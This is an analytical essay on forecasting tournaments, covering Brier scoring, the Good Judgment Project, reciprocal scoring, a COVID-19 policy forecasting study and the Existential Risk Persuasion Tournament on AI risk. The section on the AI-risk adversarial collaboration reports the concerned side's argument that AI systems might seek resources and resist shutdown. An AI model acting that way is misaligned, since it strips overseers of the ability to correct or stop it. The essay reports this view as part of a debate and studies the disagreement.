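# Forecasting tournaments as a way to improve policy debate

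## The 2014 case for settling debates by keeping score

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people assign numerical probabilities to the same future events and are scored by a common rule once the outcomes are known. The questions are usually narrow and dated, such as whether a particular head of government will leave office before 1 January. Meteorologists worked out the scoring around 1950, and in 2011 the US intelligence community began to sponsor large tournaments on world politics. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argued that these contests could also make experts answerable for their claims and break deadlocks in polarized policy debates. They gave reasons to hope that tournaments would improve debate, but nearly all their evidence is about accuracy.

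### How a prediction avoids being wrong

Most policy arguments contain predictions. A central banker who wants higher interest rates and a colleague who wants lower ones expect different things to happen. Events rarely show which of them understood the economy better, in large part because of how people word their predictions. People say that, all else equal, a policy "might" lead to some result. Outside a laboratory all else is never equal, and "might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, depending on context. Tetlock and colleagues point out that if the result doesn't appear, the forecaster can still say that it almost happened or that it will happen later.

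Vague wording can mislead even people on the same side. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote in their report to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy took the words as favorable odds. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) use the episode in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* to show the harm that leaving out a number can do.

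A tournament removes most of the room for explaining away a bad forecast. Forecasters must give a number instead of saying that something "might" happen. A deadline fixed in advance keeps them from claiming that it will still happen later, and written criteria for resolution (the settling of a question by an observed outcome) keep them from claiming that it almost happened. Everyone answers the same questions, so nobody can claim to have faced harder ones, and the scores are public, so everyone can see a bad record. One lost round proves little, and the loser can dismiss it, but according to the 2014 article, this gets harder with each further loss.

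### Why the score rewards honesty

None of this would help if forecasters could improve their scores by misstating their beliefs. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up exactly this problem at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could be tempted to play the verification system instead of reporting what they expected. His solution, in the form most people now use for yes-or-no questions, is the squared difference between forecast and outcome:

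Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. She may report any number she likes, and her expected score weights the two possible results by her own belief:

| Reported probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
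| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting what she believes, whatever that belief is. If she believes the probability is p and reports r, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The first term is the uncertainty of the event as she sees it, which her report can't change. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when r equals p. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. This one penalizes understating and overstating confidence equally, so if she believes 0.7, reporting 0.5 hurts her expected score as much as reporting 0.9.

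Brier's original version adds the squared errors for every possible outcome, so scores on a yes-or-no question range from 0 to 2 and are double those given above. Some of the tournament research uses this scale.

### What the tournaments had shown by 2014

Tetlock collected the first large set of scored political forecasts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In it, 284 specialists made about 29,000 predictions on matters such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war. According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, the project ran for almost 20 years, and participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing. Experts with a strong need for closure, whom Tetlock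 called hedgehogs, did worse than the more eclectic "foxes" and were more reluctant to admit mistakes.

By 2014 Tetlock thought people were drawing overly pessimistic conclusions from the study. It had recorded how experts forecast when little was at stake. They were not in a formal competition, and he had promised wary professionals anonymity to get them to take part.

From 2011 to 2013, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a contest that aimed instead at the best achievable performance. Five university-based research programs each recruited their own forecasters and competed for the lowest Brier score on more than 200 questions, from the price of Brent crude to leadership turnover in Zimbabwe. Tetlock and Mellers's program, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best method of combining forecasts beat the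 simple average of its control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%, and was on the right side of 50/50 in 86.2% of daily forecasts.

Some of these figures are better evidence about method than others. The 60% is the clearest, since the project randomly assigned the control group to work alone and without training. The 40% is harder to interpret because Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, a seminar for scientists and technology executives, attributed the rivals' poor showing to mismanagement rather than a lack of research expertise. As for the 86.2%, Tetlock said at the same seminar that the status quo had won on about 70% of questions in the latest year. If the earlier years were similar, someone who always bet on no change would also have done fairly well.

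Tetlock and colleagues traced the project's success to four sources. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for roughly 10% of its advantage over the other programs. Training forecasters to counter common biases improved accuracy by about 10% over no training. Working in teams, or trading in prediction markets (where prices serve as forecasts), improved it by about 10% over working alone. The largest gain, 35% over an unweighted average, came from an algorithm that combined the forecasts and then pushed the result closer to 0 or 1. Tetlock explained in 2015 that when many people with different information lean the same way, their agreement justifies more confidence than any one of them has. The four percentages have different baselines, so they cannot be added together.

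The results for training and teamwork come from randomized experiments. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, began with 2,246 participants and randomly assigned them to different kinds of training and different degrees of contact with one another. The training covered starting from how often similar events had happened before, averaging several estimates, and watching for overconfidence. It took about 45 minutes, yet its benefit lasted the whole forecasting year. Teams also beat people who worked alone, although there was some theoretical reason to expect the opposite, since independent errors tend to cancel out.

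The most contested decision was to put the top 2% of forecasters each year, called superforecasters, together in elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that, two years in a row, superforecasters did not fall back toward the average. Skeptics had told the project to expect nothing, because people who had been lucky one year would do worse the next. On questions open for at least a month, Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first week (on the 0-to-2 scale), about the same as the 0.26 that untrained individuals scored in the last week.

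It is harder to say how much of the superforecasters' performance came from talent. They also had the title and each other as teammates, and they worked far harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Nobody had tested the title's effect by giving it to a random group of ordinary forecasters, an experiment the 2014 article lists as still to be done.

The project's forecasters were also well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence roughly matched how often they were right. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) covered 494,552 forecasts over three years. On average, forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. Their calibration was close to that of weather forecasters, even though IARPA had picked the questions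 to be difficult.

The exception was forecasts of 100%, which came true only 84% of the time, and the worst were those made early in a question's life. Moore and colleagues compare them to a batter swinging for a home run. A prize can make such forecasts sensible, because a proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only from people who care about their expected score, and many contestants care about rank. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-person example. One forecaster believes an event has a 0.8 chance, her rival believes 0.9, and only the better score wins. If both are honest, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 0.2 chance. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has a 0.8 chance. Superforecaster status was also a prize for ranking high. The small overall gap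 that Moore and colleagues found suggests that few people exploited this incentive much, but a contest meant to discourage exaggeration should probably not give its top contestants a reason to exaggerate.

Rounding numerical forecasts makes them less accurate, which counts against the older objection that numbers give false precision to matters about which, as Keynes put it, "We simply do not know." Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 of the project's forecasts to the coarseness of the phrases that intelligence analysts use, then rescored them. Using two categories, roughly what "we judge" conveys, made Brier scores 31% worse on average. Three confidence levels made them about 12% worse, and seven equal categories only about 2% worse. So the case against "might" is strong, but most people have little reason to distinguish 63% from 65%. Superforecasters' scores worsened much more with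 rounding, partly because they were so close to zero that any error looked large in proportion. The verbal forecasts were simulated, though, because everyone in the data had forecast in numbers.

The project established that people can measure and improve accuracy on questions of a certain type. The average forecast in its data came 76 days before the question closed. Even on these questions, good forecasters could do badly on a single one. In September 2011, forecasters were asked whether a lethal confrontation would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, the usual rate for such events, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams ended up with a worse score on the question than untrained individuals. Mellers and colleagues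 call the killing a close call, an event that could easily have gone otherwise. They may well be right, but tournaments are supposed to stop pundits from using that excuse, and only a long run of questions can show whether a forecaster deserves it.

### Reputational bets

The second half of the 2014 article moves from forecasters to theorists. Psychologists state their theories in ordinary language, and a theorist whose prediction fails can usually explain why the experiment was not a fair test. The article proposes a remedy that draws on adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence would count for or against each side. It associates this practice with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

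In the tournament version, the rival camps first find a measurable result for which their theories give different predictions. Each camp states its prediction before anyone has seen the data and agrees to become more or less confident in its position depending on the result. These are called "reputational bets" because each side stakes its reputation rather than money.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest several subjects for forecasting contests. Defenders and critics of the idea of general cognitive ability could have bet on whether a pattern-completion test, Raven's Progressive Matrices, would predict accuracy in the IARPA tournament. It did, which favored the defenders. A second subject is unconscious racial bias. Expert witnesses had testified in court that automatic bias is so strong that organizations can hardly comply with equal-employment law unless they hold managers to numerical goals.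 In 2009, Tetlock and Gregory Mitchell had suggested that the two sides bet on how well such biases persist, in the laboratory and at work, when people must answer for their decisions. Tetlock was himself a party to this dispute, having co-written one of the two rival meta-analyses that the article cites. The third subject is the Open Science Collaboration, a project that was then repeating published psychology experiments to see which results held up. Experts could compete against simple statistical models to predict the outcomes, and past research suggested that the experts would lose.

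The article reports no rival camps that had yet placed such a bet, but it proposes how one could improve debate. It suggests that people who expect a public test soon will spend less effort justifying themselves and more criticizing their own views, and so will "learn to make more circumspect claims". Once the evidence starts to favor one side decisively, anyone who refuses to move will lose reputation, and the two sides' probabilities should converge. The passage opens with "We suspect", which is suitably tentative. The abstract mistakenly says tournaments could "increase assertion-to-evidence ratios" in polarized debates, which would mean more assertion for each piece of evidence, when the argument requires less.

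A year later Tetlock conceded that the first tournaments were "not quite up to that task", because they had concentrated on accuracy and done little to encourage good questions. Questions that resolve cleanly tend to be small. Forecasts of Spanish bond yields are easy to score but reveal little about whether the eurozone will survive, which is what people are arguing about. He suggested using clusters of small questions, with each side saying in advance how likely an event would be if its own view were correct and how likely if the other side's were. Suppose both agree that an event has a 60% chance under one view and 20% under the other. If it happens, the odds in favor of the first view should triple, so an onlooker who gave that view a 50% chance should now give it 75%. In his most ambitious version, Keynesian and pro-austerity economists would each write ten or twenty questions that they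 expected to answer better than their opponents. A camp that won on both sets of questions would have a clear victory, and the losers would look somewhat foolish if they still refused to change their minds.

Famous pundits are hard to persuade to take part. As Tetlock acknowledged, their followers already assume they are right, so winning would gain them almost nothing and losing could damage their reputations. The same reluctance arose in the 2005 study, which got around it by keeping participants anonymous. Reputational bets cannot be anonymous, because an anonymous bettor puts no reputation at risk.

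The Good Judgment Project did not have this problem, so it provides little evidence about debates. Its forecasters were volunteers who liked puzzles and competition and had no public position to defend. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that reputational penalties may explain why the forecasters were so rarely overconfident, but training clearly explains some of it. Moore and colleagues found that training cut overconfidence from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0 among people working alone. The project also scored everyone, so it had no comparable unscored group against which to measure the effect of scoring.

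## Testing the claim about moderation, and scoring questions that have no answer

In *Scientists show prediction polls can outdo prediction markets* (2017), a University of Pennsylvania press release, one of the researchers hoped that forecasters would learn to "put aside their wishful thoughts and preferences". Two years later, Mellers, Tetlock and the psychologist Hal Arkes published a test of the idea that tournaments moderate people's political views.

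### Does forecasting make people more moderate?

The three recruited people for a tournament on US domestic politics. *Why good forecasters become better people* (Harford, 2018) reports that they randomly assigned some to forecast and others to a control group. One question was whether President Trump would announce in his first 100 days that the United States would leave the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. According to Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, participants who "actively engaged" in forecasting during the two-year tournament had less polarized policy preferences than non-forecasters and attributed more moderate views to the other side. The company's summary does not give the size of these differences.

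The proposed explanation is that forecasting makes people humbler about what they know. To estimate the probability that a president will start a ruinous trade war, someone convinced that he will has to think about how he might not. The study's abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization*, groups tournaments with other exercises that have this effect, such as testing how well people understand causes and effects. Harford's example is asking people to explain how the Affordable Care Act works, which tends to make them less sure of themselves and more moderate.

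Random assignment is the best reason to think that forecasting caused the moderation. The phrase "actively engaged" is a problem, though, because people became active or inactive only after the assignment. If people with extreme views find forecasting tedious and quit, the remaining forecasters will look more moderate than the control group, which still includes such people, even if forecasting changes nobody's mind. Comparing everyone originally assigned, including those who quit, would avoid this problem. A comparison limited to active forecasters supports the causal claim only if few people dropped out, or if those who did had much the same views as those who stayed.

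Even if forecasting did moderate people, keeping score may not have been the reason. The control group made no forecasts, so the forecasters also differed from it in how much they read about politics and how often they had to imagine both outcomes. If explaining a health law is enough to make people humbler, the scores may have added little. Moving to the center is also no improvement when one side is right, and the 2014 article had predicted something more specific, that rivals would converge once the evidence decisively favored one side.

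The John Templeton Foundation funded a project to find out which parts of a tournament have such effects. The candidates included accountability, feedback on performance and contact with opponents' views. *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments* (Chen 2023), a University of Pennsylvania undergraduate thesis that Tetlock co-supervised, reports an experiment on contact with other views. In 2022, 518 members of the public forecast quantities such as carbon dioxide concentrations and the US poverty rate. They then read forecasts and reasons from five fictitious teammates, which Chen had adapted from real experts' answers, and could revise their own. Participants were randomly assigned to see either five similar views or five diverse ones.

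Seeing diverse views made no detectable difference to accuracy. People who saw similar views revised 9.7% of their forecasts, compared with 6.7% for those who saw diverse views. The similar-views group also felt warmer toward conservatives, at 46.3 on a 100-point scale compared with 40.4. If forecasters become more moderate because they encounter differing opinions, the diverse-views group should have felt warmer.

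This is weak evidence, though. The differences in warmth toward liberals and moderates were not statistically significant, and the difference toward conservatives (p of about 0.03) would not be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. Every participant forecast, and the researchers measured warmth only once, afterward, so the experiment can't show whether forecasting itself changed anyone's warmth toward these groups. A session of at most 90 minutes is also a poor substitute for two years of competition.

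### Why the questions that score well are seldom the useful ones

A tournament that reliably made people's views more moderate would still do little for a policy debate if its questions didn't address what the debate was about. Tetlock's group called this the gap between rigor and relevance. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) note that the media enjoy contests to predict how many people will die of COVID-19, but that the answers are of doubtful use to officials weighing costly options. They also see a risk of making debates worse by "publishing misleading horse-race statistics".

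The selection of questions explains much of the gap. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the IARPA questions generally concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, and that the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. These limits make scores informative, but they exclude much of what governments worry about.

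Many important outcomes are too far off for forecasts of them to be scored in time to guide policy. In one scenario, AI causes major dislocation in white-collar work by about 2040, and a government that waits until then to see who was right will be too late to prepare. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest scoring people on early warning signs instead. Each sign should correlate strongly with the distant outcome and only weakly with the other signs, so that each adds information. In 2015, experts nominated three signs for the 2040 scenario. Scores on such questions show who is good at forecasting the signs, but how closely the signs are related to the outcome remains a matter of judgment until the outcome is known.

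Rare events pose a different problem, because a year without one is weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance this year and another gives it 10%. If nothing happens, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.01, which both look excellent. The first forecaster had put a 99% chance on nothing happening and the second 90%, so the quiet year favors the first by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. At that rate, it would take 32 quiet years, treated as independent, to favor the first forecaster by 20 to 1. One catastrophe would favor the second by 10 to 1.

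Policy debates also include many claims about what would have happened under a different decision. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) observe in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that history unfolds only once, so waiting cannot resolve these claims. Policymakers imagine the alternative and fill in the gaps with their favorite theories of cause and effect.

People can agree on the facts and still disagree about the answer to a forecasting question. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues note that in 2023 analysts were still debating whether the uneasy truces in parts of Syria amounted to a cessation of hostilities. Organizers can write stricter criteria, but this risks replacing the question people care about with a narrower one. They can also leave the decision to a future panel of experts.

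### What a conditional forecast measures

One way to make a tournament useful for policy is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as how many people will die if the government mandates masks and how many will die if it doesn't. Karger, Monrad and colleagues warn against treating the difference between the two forecasts as the effect of the mandate, because governments are more likely to adopt a mandate when the epidemic is bad.

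Suppose severe and mild waves are equally likely. Without a mandate, a severe wave would kill 400,000 people and a mild one 100,000. A mandate cuts deaths by a quarter in either case, to 300,000 or 75,000. The government adopts a mandate in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones.

| Situation | Chance the wave is severe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The government chooses a mandate | 80% | 255,000 |
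| The government chooses no mandate | 20% | 160,000 |
| A mandate applies whatever the wave | 50% | 187,500 |
| No mandate applies whatever the wave | 50% | 250,000 |

The first two rows are the correct answers to the conditional questions, and they make the mandate look as if it kills 95,000 people. The last two rows show that it saves 62,500. Better forecasters won't fix this, because even someone who understands the situation perfectly should report 255,000 and 160,000 to get the best expected score. Those answers depend on what we would learn about the epidemic from the fact that a mandate was imposed, as well as on the mandate's effect.

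Karger, Monrad and colleagues instead ask forecasters for expected deaths if the policy takes effect immediately with everything else held equal, and subtract that number from a baseline forecast for the world as it is. Forecasters no longer have to consider what political circumstances would produce a mandate. The baseline still includes some chance that the government adopts the policy later, so the difference measures the effect of acting now compared with the present course. But a government will almost never impose a policy at that moment for reasons unrelated to the epidemic, so there is no outcome against which to score answers to the new question.

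### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring is a way to score forecasts when there is no outcome to check them against. The organizer recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. This resembles Keynes's imaginary beauty contest, in which entrants win by guessing which faces other entrants will choose. But here the other group's members are known for accuracy, so a forecaster who expects them to look for the truth should do the same.

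The scheme can also reward people for making no effort. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 without effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a large prize if all three answers match and nothing otherwise. If all three say 0, none of them can gain by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. The same is true if all three say 100 million or 500 million. The organizer can't tell which answer is best, because the contest was meant to find that out.

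To rule out the lazy equilibria, the paper assumes that Anna always works hard and that the others know at least one forecaster does, even if they don't know who. The prize must be worth the effort, and everyone must believe that forecasters who work hard will reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then match Anna only by doing the modeling themselves.

For a policy debate, the most doubtful assumption is that people who work hard on a question will reach the same answer. Keynesian and pro-austerity economists can both study a budget carefully and reach different numbers. If each side's payment depends on the other side's median answer, an economist may do best by reporting what her opponents think, whatever she believes.

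A more general version of the argument shows what else honesty depends on. Each forecaster forms a private estimate θᵢ of the true value θ. She cares somewhat about being right (with weight α) and somewhat about a prize for coming close to the average forecast f̄ (with weight π). Her best report is a weighted average of what she expects the truth and the other forecasts to be:

f = (α·E[θ | θᵢ] + π·E[f̄ | θᵢ]) / (α + π)

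If private estimates are right on average, the forecaster's own estimate is her best guess of both quantities, and she should report it. This is still true if every estimate is too low by the same amount and no one knows it. Everyone then reports honestly, and the average is too low by that amount. The forecasters still receive their prizes, and no one can detect the mistake from the scores.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues discuss four ways forecasters might depart from honest effort. In one, a forecaster who thinks the other group is biased could shift her forecast to match that bias. The researchers reply that this gives no advantage when everyone has a strong record, and that superforecasters have been well calibrated on many kinds of question. Their reply is reassuring only for questions similar to those on which the forecasters earned their records.

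A forecaster might also ignore something she knows because the other group probably doesn't know it. The paper's remedy is to use large teams that share information. If each person has a 10% chance of finding a fact, a team of 50 will miss it only 0.5% of the time. But the teams in its COVID-19 study had about a dozen members, and a team of 12 would miss the fact 28% of the time. Whoever finds the fact must also persuade enough teammates to move the median.

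They propose reducing laziness by choosing people who care about their reputations, requiring visible contributions to group discussions and having outside judges rate the forecasters' reasoning. To reduce collusion, they suggest keeping team membership anonymous, monitoring how people reason and using more than two teams. These precautions are sensible, but they don't rule out mistakes shared by a group that works hard and honestly.

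### How reciprocal scoring did in practice

Their first study tested whether the method makes forecasts less accurate on questions that do resolve. In early June 2021, members of an online panel forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, COVID-19 deaths in India and the temperature in Central Park. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained in three randomly assigned groups. One group competed for prizes based on closeness to the actual outcome (labelled Brier scoring in the study), and another for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third, a control group, was told that nobody would score its answers.

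The main measure was the squared error of each person's middle estimate, scaled so that zero is the control group's mean and lower is better. The median was −0.52 under reciprocal scoring, −0.53 under Brier scoring and −0.34 in the control group, where a minority of very bad forecasts raised the mean well above the median. The difference between the two scored groups was not statistically significant. A second measure also included people's estimates of how high or low the quantity might go. On that measure, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than Brier scoring (−0.51 against −0.61), though still better than no scoring (−0.32).

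People trying to predict superforecasters' forecasts did about as well as people trying to predict real outcomes, at least over a few weeks. The design made this easier in two ways. The instructions told the reciprocal group that the best way to win was "by being as accurate as possible", a conclusion forecasters are supposed to draw from the incentives. And the 17 superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on real outcomes. In a contest about the next century, neither group could compete on real outcomes. Predicting the price of oil well three weeks ahead is also little evidence that someone can estimate pandemic deaths over a hundred years.

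The second study put the method to its intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of forecasters with excellent records spent two weeks estimating US deaths from COVID-19 under 11 policies and two combinations of policies. They worked alone for the first four days and then shared forecasts and arguments within their own team. The teams ranked the policies in similar ways, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. These are some of the median estimates from the two teams combined:

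| Policy | Estimated deaths averted in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Mask mandate, free masks and three-week stay-at-home order | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order alone | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 22,250 |
| Federal mask mandate alone | 20,750 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 |

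The separate estimates for the three parts of the top combination add up to 64,750 deaths averted, but the teams expected the policies' effects to overlap. The agreement between the teams is weaker evidence than it looks. They couldn't talk to each other, but they drew on the same kinds of published models, clinical papers and news stories, so anything misleading in those could have misled both teams.

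Karger, Monrad and colleagues checked the ranking against later research. A study of 114 European areas found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and that strict mask policies probably did more than closing schools and universities. Other work found only weak evidence for contact tracing. These findings fit the ranking, but those on stay-at-home orders, the forecasters' top single policy, fit it badly. Several studies found little evidence that such orders worked better than other measures. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in the tournament was stricter than most real American ones. That may well be true, but differences in definition also affect the comparisons that support the ranking.

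The baseline forecasts offer a harder test because they can be checked against actual deaths. The forecasters expected about 280,000 US deaths in 2020, and the country reported just under 379,000, near the 75th percentile of their estimates. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 and gave only a 5% chance to more than 300,000, but the country had already reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. Both teams' estimates were too low. Someone who had correctly predicted 379,000 for 2020 would have lost money because that forecast was roughly 100,000 above the other team's median. Errors in the baseline don't necessarily change the ranking of policies, but a larger epidemic would probably have changed how many lives each policy saved.

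In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by 15% on average. The most common reason, given by seven people, was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's "even if it was objectively inaccurate". Four people cited suspected bias in the other group and three cited information it might lack, both problems the paper had anticipated.

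Agreement with the group still has some value. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues cite research in which the people whose forecasts were closest to the group's combined forecast were among the most accurate. An organizer can therefore identify promising forecasters before any question resolves. This works when the group as a whole is roughly right, which is hardest to know on the questions for which reciprocal scoring was invented.

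Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept a version of this limit. They call scores against outcomes the gold standard and scores against other people's judgments the silver standard. They would trust the silver standard only where it demonstrably reduces noise or bias, or helps to predict things that can be measured. For existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), they mainly propose pairing each distant question with a reciprocal one. A forecaster would estimate the chance of an engineered pandemic within 25 years and also predict the other team's median estimate. The second forecast can be scored within days, and the first if the question ever resolves. They would also use reciprocal questions for matters that never resolve, such as which questions are most worth asking and which explanations are most insightful.

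Critics object that long-range forecasts soon become no better than chance. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock reply that the most useful people in such a tournament will probably be good at revising short-range forecasts, and that better foresight over one to five years could still save a great many lives. Their reply is plausible for dangers that build up visibly, but much less so for those that give little warning. Later in 2022, the organizers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) used reciprocal scoring for forecasts that nobody could check in time.

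## Two attempts to settle disagreement about AI risk

Participants in the XPT forecast events that could kill everyone, in which case nobody could score the forecasts. Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger planned the tournament in 2021, when they could find no systematic survey of what experts and good forecasters thought about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock co-founded and where Karger is a research director, ran it from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats. FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but an FRI announcement lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

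Karger described the four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first forecast alone, then revised their forecasts in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, FRI put superforecasters and experts together in mixed teams. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, writing about five million words in all. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the winners received cash. FRI also rewarded accuracy, but for events as distant as 2100 it relied on reciprocal scoring.

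These were the final forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% (AI experts) |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% (nuclear experts) |
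| Extinction from natural causes such as asteroids | about 0.004% | 0.004% |

The experts and superforecasters agreed about asteroids (last row), where past data supply a rough rate, and disagreed about the risks that have no such rate. If the experts exaggerated every danger, they would probably have given a higher figure for asteroids too.

The experts and superforecasters also disagreed less about AI's abilities than about its effects. The experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, in 2046, and the superforecasters expected one in 2060. But AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% or 3%.

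Four months of argument changed little. The experts lowered their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters lowered theirs from 0.5% to 0.38%, moving away from the experts' view. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger doubts that persuasion caused even this narrowing, since AI safety was getting more attention in the news at the time. He recalled an expert who based a forecast on a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence, and the two made no further progress.

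Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants may have failed to move closer together because they were looking for support for what they already believed instead of methodically weighing evidence. People doing this would be especially unlikely to converge once "the risks of embarrassing accuracy feedback receded". The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

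If this is right, it supports the 2014 claim that people are more disciplined when they expect to be scored. It also means that tournaments lose that discipline on the questions where FRI most wanted it. But the evidence also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable. Someone who believes this should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Track records don't settle the matter either, since FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the short-run questions.

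### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

Some readers of the XPT results suspected that the participants hadn't debated the issues properly. The blogger Scott Alexander thought many of them had barely encountered the arguments about human extinction from AI before, and that a couple of months' discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes FRI's follow-up, an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023.

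FRI recruited 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two experts from the XPT) and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The two groups disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. FRI chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the initial gap is not evidence of how opinion differs in general.

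Over eight weeks, the median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31 hours. Participants read, argued on an online forum and met in pairs every two weeks, usually with a moderator, to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes (questions whose answers would change their minds). The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

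The two groups persuaded each other even less than that suggests. The skeptics' mean forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, rather than rising toward the concerned group's. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six credited how policymakers and the public had responded to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first, Alexander's, was that the two sides hadn't engaged with or understood each other. The researchers call their evidence against it moderate, which seems fair. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written. The concerned group knew that the skeptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted theory without examples. The skeptics knew that the concerned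 group thought AI systems with almost any goal might seek resources and resist shutdown.

The skeptics' summaries don't include any version of one concerned participant's argument that survival requires many things to go right. This argument mirrors the skeptics' favorite one, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Some participants also complained that the other side misunderstood them. Still, 80 hours wasn't enough to settle the disagreement, which makes it harder to blame on a lack of engagement.

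### What might change their minds by 2030

A second possibility was that the two sides expected different things in the next few years, in which case events would settle the argument fairly soon. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and set aside about an hour for each of four others.

To rank the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues used two measures. Call the ultimate question U (will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100?) and the possible crux C. The value of information (VOI) is how much one person expects to learn about U from the answer to C:

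VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(C) · H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) · H(P(U | not C))]

H(p) = −p · log₁₀ p − (1 − p) · log₁₀(1 − p)

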